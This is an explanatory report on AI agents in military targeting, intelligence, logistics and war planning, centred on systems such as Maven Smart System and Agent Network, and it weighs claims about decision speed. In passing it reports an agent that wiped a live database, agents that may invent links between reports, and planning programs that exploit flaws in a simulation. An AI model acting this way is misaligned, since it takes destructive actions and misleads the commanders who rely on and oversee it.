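# AI agents in military and intelligence work, and whether decision speed is a source of national power

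## What are military AI agents, and what does decision speed mean?

Military AI agents are programs that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for multi-step tasks, such as searching satellite images, drafting plans or probing computer networks, with little human direction. Most recent ones run on the same language models as chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Officials and the companies that sell agents defend them largely by arguing that the side that decides faster wins. Some go further and treat speed as a source of national power, meaning both a state's capacity to get the outcomes it wants from other states and the resources that give it that capacity.

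"Agent" and "speed" each have several meanings in this debate. Companies use "agent" for anything from a chatbot to a swarm of drones. People who praise or fear speed may be thinking of a decision a commander makes in half an hour, a three-day planning cycle or a ten-year purchasing programme.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and data, with little human direction between steps. Suppose a naval intelligence officer tells an agent to watch a port and report unusual ship movements. The model first turns this goal into a plan. It might decide to fetch the list of ships due that week, compare it with the positions that ships broadcast by radio, and check any mismatch against satellite images. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, in this case a database of ship positions. The reply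 is called an observation. If it shows that a cargo ship stopped broadcasting at two in the morning, the model might revise its plan to order a radar image of the berth, look up the ship's owner, and check whether the ship went silent on earlier visits. The model uses each reply to choose its next request, and the cycle continues until the agent has something to report or reaches a limit set by its operators.

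The revision distinguishes this from an ordinary alarm. A programmer could write a rule that flags silent ships, but would have to anticipate them. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, note that software agents have existed for decades in narrow fields such as airline scheduling. In their account, the language model adds the ability to pursue a goal in varied settings without a programmer scripting each one. They divide an agent into four parts: a perception module that takes in data, a cognitive module that plans, an action module that operates tools, and a learning module that adjusts to feedback. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, with adaptability, and with how much the system does alone. The port agent would rank fairly low because its goal is narrow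 and was chosen by a person.

There is no generally accepted definition of agentic AI, and vendors take advantage of this. Rickli and Knappe cite a 2025 count which found that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell AI agents actually did. The industry calls this mislabeling "agent washing". A press release about a military agent may therefore describe a relabeled chatbot.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in early 2026, found models less reliable on projects with many steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Models have improved since, but even an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, finishes a fifty-step task without error only about 60 percent of the time (0.99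 multiplied by itself fifty times). Agents that check their work do better, which is one reason the observation step matters.

### Chatbots, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A chatbot answers a question, then waits for the next one. It may use the same model as an agent, but nobody has connected it to tools and left it running. A decision-support system is software that gives people information, options or rankings and leaves the choice to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This last definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, which is central to much of the public argument.

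These terms sort systems by different properties, so they overlap. "Agent" describes how the software works, while "decision-support system" describes who makes the choice. If the port agent gives an officer a ranked list of suspicious ships, it is both. An autonomous weapon need not contain an agent in the modern sense. As Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, decades before anyone had a usable language model. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in April that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) inside an autonomous weapon.

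The rules for autonomous weapons do not cover most of what military agents do. The Department of Defense's directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It does not cover the port agent, even if a commander later sinks a ship based on the agent's report. Just Security identifies a gap here. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and it is unclear where such a system would fit in the Pentagon's categories. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

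### The kill chain

Military planners call the process of detecting a target, striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference page for military readers, lists its six steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), part of American joint doctrine, uses these steps for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation.

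If the port belonged to an enemy in wartime, the silent ship might be a minelayer. Finding it means detecting it as a possible target, which the agent did when it flagged the missing signal. Fixing it means establishing exactly where and what it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of craft it is, then, where possible, what it intends. Tracking means keeping sensors on the ship as it moves. In the target step, staff match a weapon to the ship, check the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force), estimate the harm to people on the quay and obtain approval. Engaging the ship means attacking it, and assessing means determining whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

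AI tools already help with most of this chain. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists the tasks: merging intelligence from many sources, classifying and tracking objects, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage, and judging the results of a strike. It describes many separate tools doing separate jobs, with differing amounts of automation and people working between them, and rejects the common picture of one algorithm that turns raw data into an approved target. A drawback of this arrangement is that an early error can carry through the chain. If the silent ship is a fishing boat with a broken transmitter and the fix step goes wrong, every later step can work correctly and still lead to an attack on the wrong target.

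### Approval, veto or neither

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches three popular terms for the human role in a weapon's choice of target to the Pentagon's official terms. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. American policy counts both the second and third kinds as autonomous weapons, since they can fire without further input.

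The same scale applies to an unarmed agent. The officer might approve every satellite request, monitor the agent's log with the power to halt it, or read its report the next morning. The last arrangement is tolerable for port-watching, because a mistake only wastes a satellite pass. It is more dangerous when the agent's output goes straight to a missile battery, because a mistake could kill people.

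An outsider cannot tell how much control a human has over a machine by looking at it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. This restriction is a choice, so a commander under pressure could presumably lift it. The Russian V2U drone is at the far end of the scale, since it reportedly perceives, selects and attacks targets with no operator control, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

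American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March that a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The Department of Defense directive also makes a concession to speed, since nobody has time to approve each shot at a missile salvo. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they target equipment such as incoming missiles.

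### From Project Maven to agents

In the United States, this history begins in 2017 with Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone video with image-recognition software. Google employees protested against the project in 2018. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, brings many sources of intelligence onto one screen. Language models reached classified American networks in 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude, and in 2025 the Pentagon contracted for $800 million of work across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to RUSI. Commercial agents that could operate a computer for their users, such as OpenAI's Operator, came out in early 2025. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy included an Agent Network, a project to use agents in battle management. Rickli and Knappe describe this sequence as three waves, from AI that predicts, through AI that generates text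 and images, to AI that acts. In April 2026 they still considered many real-world uses of agents experimental.

### Three kinds of speed

In the silent ship example, the agent's report might reach headquarters at 3:00, and at 3:30 a commander might order a patrol aircraft to investigate. Decision speed is the time from receiving information to an authorised decision, which here is thirty minutes. The aircraft then takes two hours to arrive, and headquarters waits another ninety minutes for a satellite pass to confirm what the crew saw, so the whole cycle takes four hours. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes such cycles, relative to its opponent. If an agent cuts the commander's thirty minutes to one, decision speed improves thirtyfold, but the cycle shortens by about 12 percent.

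The value of a faster decision therefore depends on what else takes time in the cycle. The U.S. Air Force normally spends 72 to 96 hours preparing each day's air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, and about 24 hours executing it, with about five orders in progress at once. It attributes these timelines to the physical constraints of time and distance. Software can speed up the planning, but aircraft still need time to refuel and fly. In dynamic targeting, by contrast, a force may have to finish within minutes, before the target is gone, so a commander's delay can use up most of the time available.

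The boldest claims concern decision speed. Tshilidzi Marwala wrote in the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* in April 2026 that algorithms have cut decisions within the OODA loop from hours of deliberation to seconds or even milliseconds. The OODA loop is the strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Marwala gives no example in which this speedup was measured. A computer can produce a recommendation in milliseconds, but the recommendation becomes a decision in the sense used here only when someone with authority accepts it or has agreed beforehand to let the machine proceed. In the second case, the process runs at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to review each step.

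Reports from the 2026 Iran war mostly concern tempo. RUSI cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how quickly anyone chose a target, because staff may have worked on many targets in parallel, and air forces routinely prepare fixed targets days ahead. A force can strike at a high rate even when each decision is slow, if enough people and machines make decisions at the same time.

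A third kind of speed is how quickly a military adopts and improves its tools, and much official language about moving faster refers to this. The White House memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they can adopt the most advanced models rapidly. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technological change. The same month, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, described new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which concerns how the Pentagon produces its software. Adoption takes months or years. It can eventually shorten decisions, but a navy that buys the port agent quickly and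 still sends its reports through the same five offices will not decide any sooner.

Fears of accidental war are mainly about decision speed and tempo. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Marwala describes how it might happen between machines. One side's system estimates a 70 percent chance of attack and triggers defensive preparations, and the other side's system classifies those preparations as a sign of imminent attack. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Speed can weaken it even if no system malfunctions. If the minelayer's captain expects the enemy to sink his ship within minutes of spotting it, he has a reason to sail and lay his mines before the crisis becomes a war.

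## How do agents shorten the path from reconnaissance to a strike?

American forces now run much of their targeting through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that puts sensor data on a map, marks possible targets, suggests weapons and sends orders to the units that will fire. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

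Agents are the newest part of Maven, but its time savings seem to come mostly from older, more mundane improvements. Palantir connected databases that did not work together, and image-recognition software now scans images before a person does.

### One target through Maven

Suppose that in wartime an enemy crew drives a truck-mounted missile launcher out of a shed, planning to fire and return to cover within the hour. A satellite photographs the truck, a drone films it, and a listening post picks up the crew's radio. Before Maven, these clues might have arrived on systems that could not read one another's data, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected at different terminals, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts all the feeds on one map, though the analyst still chooses where to look. The version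 at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If his recollection is roughly right, a tool that only doubled the speed of analysis would have saved less than 2 percent of their working time.

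Next, a computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, scans the pictures and draws a yellow box around the truck. People used to do this by watching screens, but there were never enough people. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now see them in minutes with targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

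Detection also introduces the first errors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, described the earliest version to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. American troops in Somalia tried it on drone video, but the software judged each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the troops soon gave up on it. It later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Bloomberg's figures from 2024, carried by the news platform Nordot, were better but still poor. Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Those numbers are old, and the developers retrain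 their models often; early in the Ukraine war they did it overnight. But when Stanley and Mazol praised the current version in September, they talked about users, speed and targets struck, and gave no error rate.

An analyst then has to confirm or reject the yellow box. For the launcher, this might mean checking the video against the radio intercept and considering whether the truck could be a crane. Maven speeds this up by showing the evidence side by side and letting the analyst answer with a click. One officer told Manson that he had found himself rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He could see little of why the machine had flagged each object, according to GZERO Media (2026). Some of the time saved at this step may therefore come from less checking, unlike the time saved in fetching satellite images. Psychologists call this danger automation bias, the tendency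 to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

Once the analyst confirms the launcher, the software lists the aircraft, artillery and other weapons in the area that could hit it, and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this component the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. An officer compares the options and picks one. Stanley has said that going from identifying a target to acting on it used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

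The request then goes up the chain of command inside the same program, and a commander approves or refuses it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. Approval can be the last thing a person does before the weapon receives its data. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, a Janes article that draws on conversations with Palantir in May 2026, describes trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. In another example from Palantir, its software sent the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. Palantir says each military decides how much of this to automate, within the law.

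Forces can also do some of the slow physical work while the data is still arriving. In a recent exercise, according to the Pentagon, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher into a transport plane and deployed it while Maven was sending them targeting data.

After the strike, the officer watches the result through the same drone and satellite feeds, and analysts record whether the launcher was destroyed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven has also been able to review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes since late 2024, when the system gained a language model. This affects tempo more than decision speed, since the next cycle can begin almost as soon as the last one ends.

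The soldiers Manson watched developing Maven in 2023 and 2024 counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

A launcher caught in the open is a dynamic target. Strikes planned in advance involve more people. Defense One describes an intelligence staff that compiles thousands of possible targets and a separate "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to the targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the list into a war plan, and the operations staff writes the orders. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, but nobody has published which ones, so it is hard to say whether the lawyer gets more or less time.

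### What language models and agents add

The launcher has been destroyed, and the commander wants to know where the other five are. With a language model, the commander can type that question in plain English instead of having an analyst filter weeks of detections by place, date and vehicle type and then look for a pattern. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. Here, the model might find that launchers tend to appear a few hours after a fuel lorry visits a certain depot. Batir said that the models can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and draft possible courses of action. In this example, those might be bombing the depot or following the lorry.

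CSIS used unpublished Palantir documents to list the tools that shorten this path. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants connected to an organisation's own data and tools, which makes them agents in the sense used here. Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions that run on language models. In a Palantir demonstration from March 2026, an agent received detections from a drone's sensors and recommended next steps. Another tool helps staff work out what they may legally show to allies, which can delay a joint operation for longer than finding targets does. Much of this evidence comes from Palantir, which sells the software, and a demonstration it gave in 2023 showed features that it had planned but not yet built.

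Journalists disagree about how close the language model gets to the choice of target. Defense One describes Claude, which Maven used during the Iran war, as an add-on and a sophisticated interface. It notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and that Claude helps other modules work together without recommending targets directly. Manson similarly says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models do not find targets by vision but speed up the processes around a decision. Klare, however, reports that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance.

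Both accounts could be true if the model turns a commander's request into searches and other software supplies the entries. Even then, "interface" understates the model's role. Ranking one radar above another is a military judgement, and an officer with forty strikes to assign will probably start at the top of the list. The model is replaceable. DefenseScoop reported that, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October.

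### Agent Network

In most of the Maven examples above, a person starts the work by opening a map or asking a question. The agents in Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, instead scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and bring a commander options when they find something. The aim is to shorten the time between a critical development and a response, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

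Stanley's office leads the project, with the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The Pentagon names two contractors, Palantir and Lumbra. Lumbra is a newer company, led by veterans and former intelligence staff, that makes software for coordinating several AI systems. The announcement promises clear options, not decisions, "within seconds". In the missile launcher example, an agent might notice the shed door opening, check the radio intercepts, look up which aircraft are nearby and present two plans before any analyst has opened the image.

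The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By that description, it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. But if agents watch a thousand developments and present six, they have made a kind of selection, because the commander who makes the final decision cannot weigh options that were never presented. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but the launch announcement contained no results.

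Doubts about whether agents are reliable enough appeared with the launch. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a mathematical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the fragment of text it reads or writes. Sikka argues that the model is therefore bound to make errors on problems that need more computation than this limit allows. The premise is sound, but it matters less for agents than it appears to. An agent can do more computation by writing out long chains of reasoning, and it can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program, as the port agent did when it queried a database. The theorem also gives no error rate for the comparatively simple job of noticing that a shed door has opened, which would have to be measured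 by testing.

Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries that an agent will be confidently wrong while nobody is watching it, and pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. In Agent Network, an agent might similarly invent a link between two reports, which would then appear in a tidy list of options.

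The number of agents may be the harder problem. An unnamed defence official who works on intelligence security, outside the Agent Network programme, told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and were excited about letting staff build their own. The official said that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one person's opinion, but it fits with tools such as Maven Logic, which are designed to let people who are not programmers build more agents. For example, a staff officer might build an agent to watch one road, then move to another post. Someone's briefing could still depend on the agent after everyone has forgotten that it ignores trucks under a certain length.

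Computing power is also a limit. Agents that scan everything all the time need a lot of it, and it has to be secure when the data is classified. Mazol called computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges and said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

### How much faster?

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That older cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American history. The comparison, which is the best-known figure for Maven, comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers and software developers practise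 the whole targeting process together, beginning with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

This compares staff numbers at supposedly equal performance, so it does not mean that Maven made anything a hundred times faster. It also compares an exercise with a war, in which the Iraq cell had to find real targets among civilians while the people it was hunting tried to hide. Probasco does not say how anyone measured "performance" and gives no accuracy figure for either cell. She deliberately left out operational details because the system was in use. The count of 20 also seems to leave out the people outside the cell who made its work possible, including developers from at least 21 companies. Even allowing for all this, the saving in labour was probably large.

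A second number from the same exercises has changed meaning as it was repeated. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped a unit could one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx later turned this hope about decisions into a claim that Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes an hour. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each.

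The other famous estimates come from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, whom CSIS cites. The official said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS calls 1,000 strikes in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Together, these figures suggest a rise from roughly 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000.

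These rates count targets processed by software, and a processed target may still need a lawyer, a weapon and a commander's attention. On the first day of the Iran war, with a language model already in the system, American forces struck about 1,000 targets, not 5,000. The official gave no error rate with either multiplier. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement, but doesn't measure either.

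According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 70 possible targets to Ukrainian forces on some days in 2022, and 267 on its record day. The Ukrainians then decided what to attack. There is no public figure for how many of the 267 the software had identified correctly.

### Intelligence that leads to no strike

Most of what intelligence agencies look at never becomes a target, but someone still has to count the ships in a harbour, notice a new runway or update a map. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who directs the NGA, told Congress in April 2026 that the data her agency takes in would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. She said that analysts already use computer vision, including Maven's, to detect objects automatically and decide what deserves attention first (Bredenkamp 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). This sorting is called triage. An analyst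 who once opened 500 images of quiet airfields might now open only the 12 in which the number of aircraft has changed.

ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the agency also wants to cut some workflows from hours to minutes, and that its analysts increasingly rely on AI "agents" to identify objects. The term is questionable here, because Maven's computer vision has identified objects for years without being an agent. A program would count as an agent if, after identifying an object, it ordered another image or searched old reports to explain what it found.

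The NGA has automated reporting further than Maven's designers have automated strikes, because it issues some products that no person has worked on. Freedberg (2025) reported that by June 2025 the agency did this so routinely that it had created a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know when no human hands had touched what they were looking at. The label helps the first reader, but it helps less if a staff officer copies the finding into a briefing without it, or if an agent reads the finding as one source among many.

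Routine work such as map-making still matters to targeting. In March 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) asked companies for software that automatically extracts features from imagery and maps, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. The agency hopes to reduce manual work and improve accuracy. The improved accuracy may matter more than the time saved. A preliminary military assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that American intelligence maps had not shown the building's conversion from military to civilian use.

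Evidence on collecting images and signals is more general. Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, said in May 2026 that the agency must use AI to protect its satellites, monitor adversaries and deliver intelligence on time (NRO, *AI revolutionizing NRO’s delivery of space-based capabilities critical to national security*, 2026).

Measured benefits are even harder to find here than in targeting. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the NGA's director reported that key publication rates had risen nearly eightfold over three years. He was referring to products with cabinet-level readers, and he mentioned world events, not AI, as the background to the rise. More reports may also just shift the backlog from analysts to readers. The agency is rebuilding its workforce after cuts in 2025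 by seeking applicants with some AI skills, and it is training its existing staff, according to Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026).

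## What do agents do in logistics and staff planning?

Before a force can strike, it needs fuel, food, spare parts and a plan written by its staff. The American military is adding AI to both supply and planning, though many of the tools are forecasting models or chatbots, not agents. Officials often say the tools save time but rarely say how much, and the best-known figure comes from the marketing of a company that sells planning software.

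### Supplies, transport and repairs

The Defense Logistics Agency buys most of the everyday goods that American forces use. Its Troop Support branch has begun to improve its supply forecasts with AI tools and an initiative called DART. Brigadier General Sean Kelly, who commands the branch, told the Department of War that this was an initial phase and that he hoped to move within a year to models that anticipate what troops will need. The agency was aiming for 85 percent "planned support accuracy" by September 2026. Hitting that target would be weak evidence that the AI tools work, because the branch is also getting rid of analog processes and pressing suppliers to deliver on time.

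The Department of War reported that Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, has advised colleagues not to wait for perfect data, since people already make decisions with imperfect data. That advice is reasonable while people still check the results. A clerk who knows that one depot always reports late can allow for the delay, but an agent that places orders by itself may not.

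U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, already uses AI in its regular work. Its commander, General Randall Reed, said AI helps predict when weather or rough seas will slow a shipment and when to reroute it, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). During the Iran war, after Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz, the command sent aircraft and other traffic through different ports and airfields and spread its fuel across more storage sites. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that Reed credited data tools and "smart" systems with helping the command develop options and make decisions faster, but he gave no figures and did not mention agents. The usefulness of such tools for rerouting also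 depends on whether other airfields are available and have fuel.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps was testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war in August. The Army is trying to use AI and robot boats to supply the Pacific, according to *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Hlad, 2026).

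The Air Force's PANDA maintenance system uses sensor readings and repair records to predict which aircraft parts are about to fail. It is in routine use and predates current AI agents. When a prediction is accurate, mechanics can replace the part during scheduled maintenance if they have a spare.

Contracting looks well suited to language models, since much of the work is writing and comparing documents. An agent could draft a purchase request or compare bids, but only an authorised contracting officer can sign a contract for the American government. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, which announced a tool for building agents without programming, also proposed that comptrollers use it to analyse financial data.

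### A brigade runs short of fuel

Advocates of agents often use fuel as an example. In the Belfer Center's *AI’s New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), two military fellows at Harvard proposed that agents could spot shortages of fuel and munitions before they occur. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes hypothetical agents that recommend resupply before anyone radios for it.

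Suppose an armoured brigade plans to attack at 6 a.m. on Thursday and fight for two days. (The numbers are invented.) One agent reads fuel reports, the planned routes, the weather and records of earlier operations, and forecasts that the brigade will burn 150,000 litres a day. A second agent compares this with the 200,000 litres the brigade has and finds that the fuel will run out at about 2 p.m. on Friday, 100,000 litres short of what the brigade needs. A third compares two roads from the depot and picks a 160-kilometre detour because the shorter road crosses a bridge too weak for loaded tankers. A fourth drafts an order for ten tankers carrying 10,000 litres each, and an officer checks and signs it.

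| Step | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand and find the shortage | 3 hours | 10 minutes |
| Compare routes | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Draft, check and sign the order | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Load the tankers | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Drive to the brigade | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Pump out the fuel | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| **Total** | **14 hours** | **8.5 hours** |

The agents save five and a half hours, all of it in the office. If the brigade can find only five tankers, the tankers have to drive back, reload and make a second delivery, which adds 12 hours with or without agents. Five more tankers would save over twice as much time as the agents do. If the depot holds only 60,000 litres, or shelling closes the detour, a faster order doesn't help.

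The early warning may be worth more than the faster paperwork. If an agent finds the shortage on Tuesday, the tankers can arrive before the attack begins, whether the order took 15 minutes or an hour. The commander can also shorten or postpone the attack. Mantz, a Pentagon research official, described this kind of use to DefenseScoop, saying AI would help a commander decide whether a force has the supplies to begin its next operation.

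The forecast is only as accurate as the fuel reports. If one battalion has kept radio silence since Monday while running its engines, the agent may be using an old figure, and the brigade will run out of fuel well before Friday afternoon.

### Drafting and testing war plans

Staff officers planning that attack would normally start with mission analysis, working out what the higher headquarters wants, what forces they have and what the enemy might do. They then draft several alternative plans, called courses of action, such as crossing a river at night or going around it. They play these out against an imagined enemy and recommend one to the commander. Agents could take on parts of each stage. One might read the order and its annexes and draft the alternatives, while another sets up a simulation, runs each plan many times and sends back the weak points for revision.

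Thunderforge is the main American attempt to build this. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The Pentagon did not disclose the value of the prototype contract. The commands for the Pacific and Europe were to use the system first (DefenseScoop, 2025), for tasks that included designing campaigns and dividing resources across a theatre (Defense One, 2025). That June, the Pacific command was preparing to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff plans against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

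By October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Breaking Defense material about a Scale AI e-book, had reported that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. It attributed the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization." It also reported that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, rather than the weeks that specialist coding takes. The advertisement for the same e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, overstates the first result by offering to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent. Mission analysis is only one stage of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, making it 36 percent faster shortens the whole process by 9 percent.

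The 36 percent figure is plausible, and it comes from a comparison with control groups, which is better evidence than most claims in this field have. But it is hard to say how far to trust it without knowing how many teams took part, who ran the test and how they judged quality.

Students ran a smaller experiment, described in Small Wars Journal. Fourteen of them did a mission analysis by hand, while a team of two built agents on a Palantir platform to do the same job. The article presents its findings as a blueprint for faster mission analysis. However, with only one team on each side, the experiment can't separate the effect of the agents from the skill of the two people who built them. Team size could also affect speed, because two people need less time to agree than fourteen do.

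European companies are working on similar tools. Airbus is developing a framework for battlefield decisions and has defined about 90 specialised agents for it. One selects relevant images and sensor data, and another sends drones or satellites to collect more.

Faster simulation lets a program test thousands of plans, but the program will tend to favour those that exploit whatever the simulation gets wrong. If the simulated enemy never blows up bridges, the winning plan may depend on a bridge. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, makes a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, which examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action. He accepts that such systems can speed up operations and relieve staffs but, drawing on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, warns against relying too much on quantitative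 scores.

### The CSIS study of the Napoleonic staff

American headquarters divide their staff into numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, a layout that goes back to Napoleon's army. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a CSIS study (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), argues that this structure is too slow for war fought with AI agents and proposes three replacements, each with fewer people.

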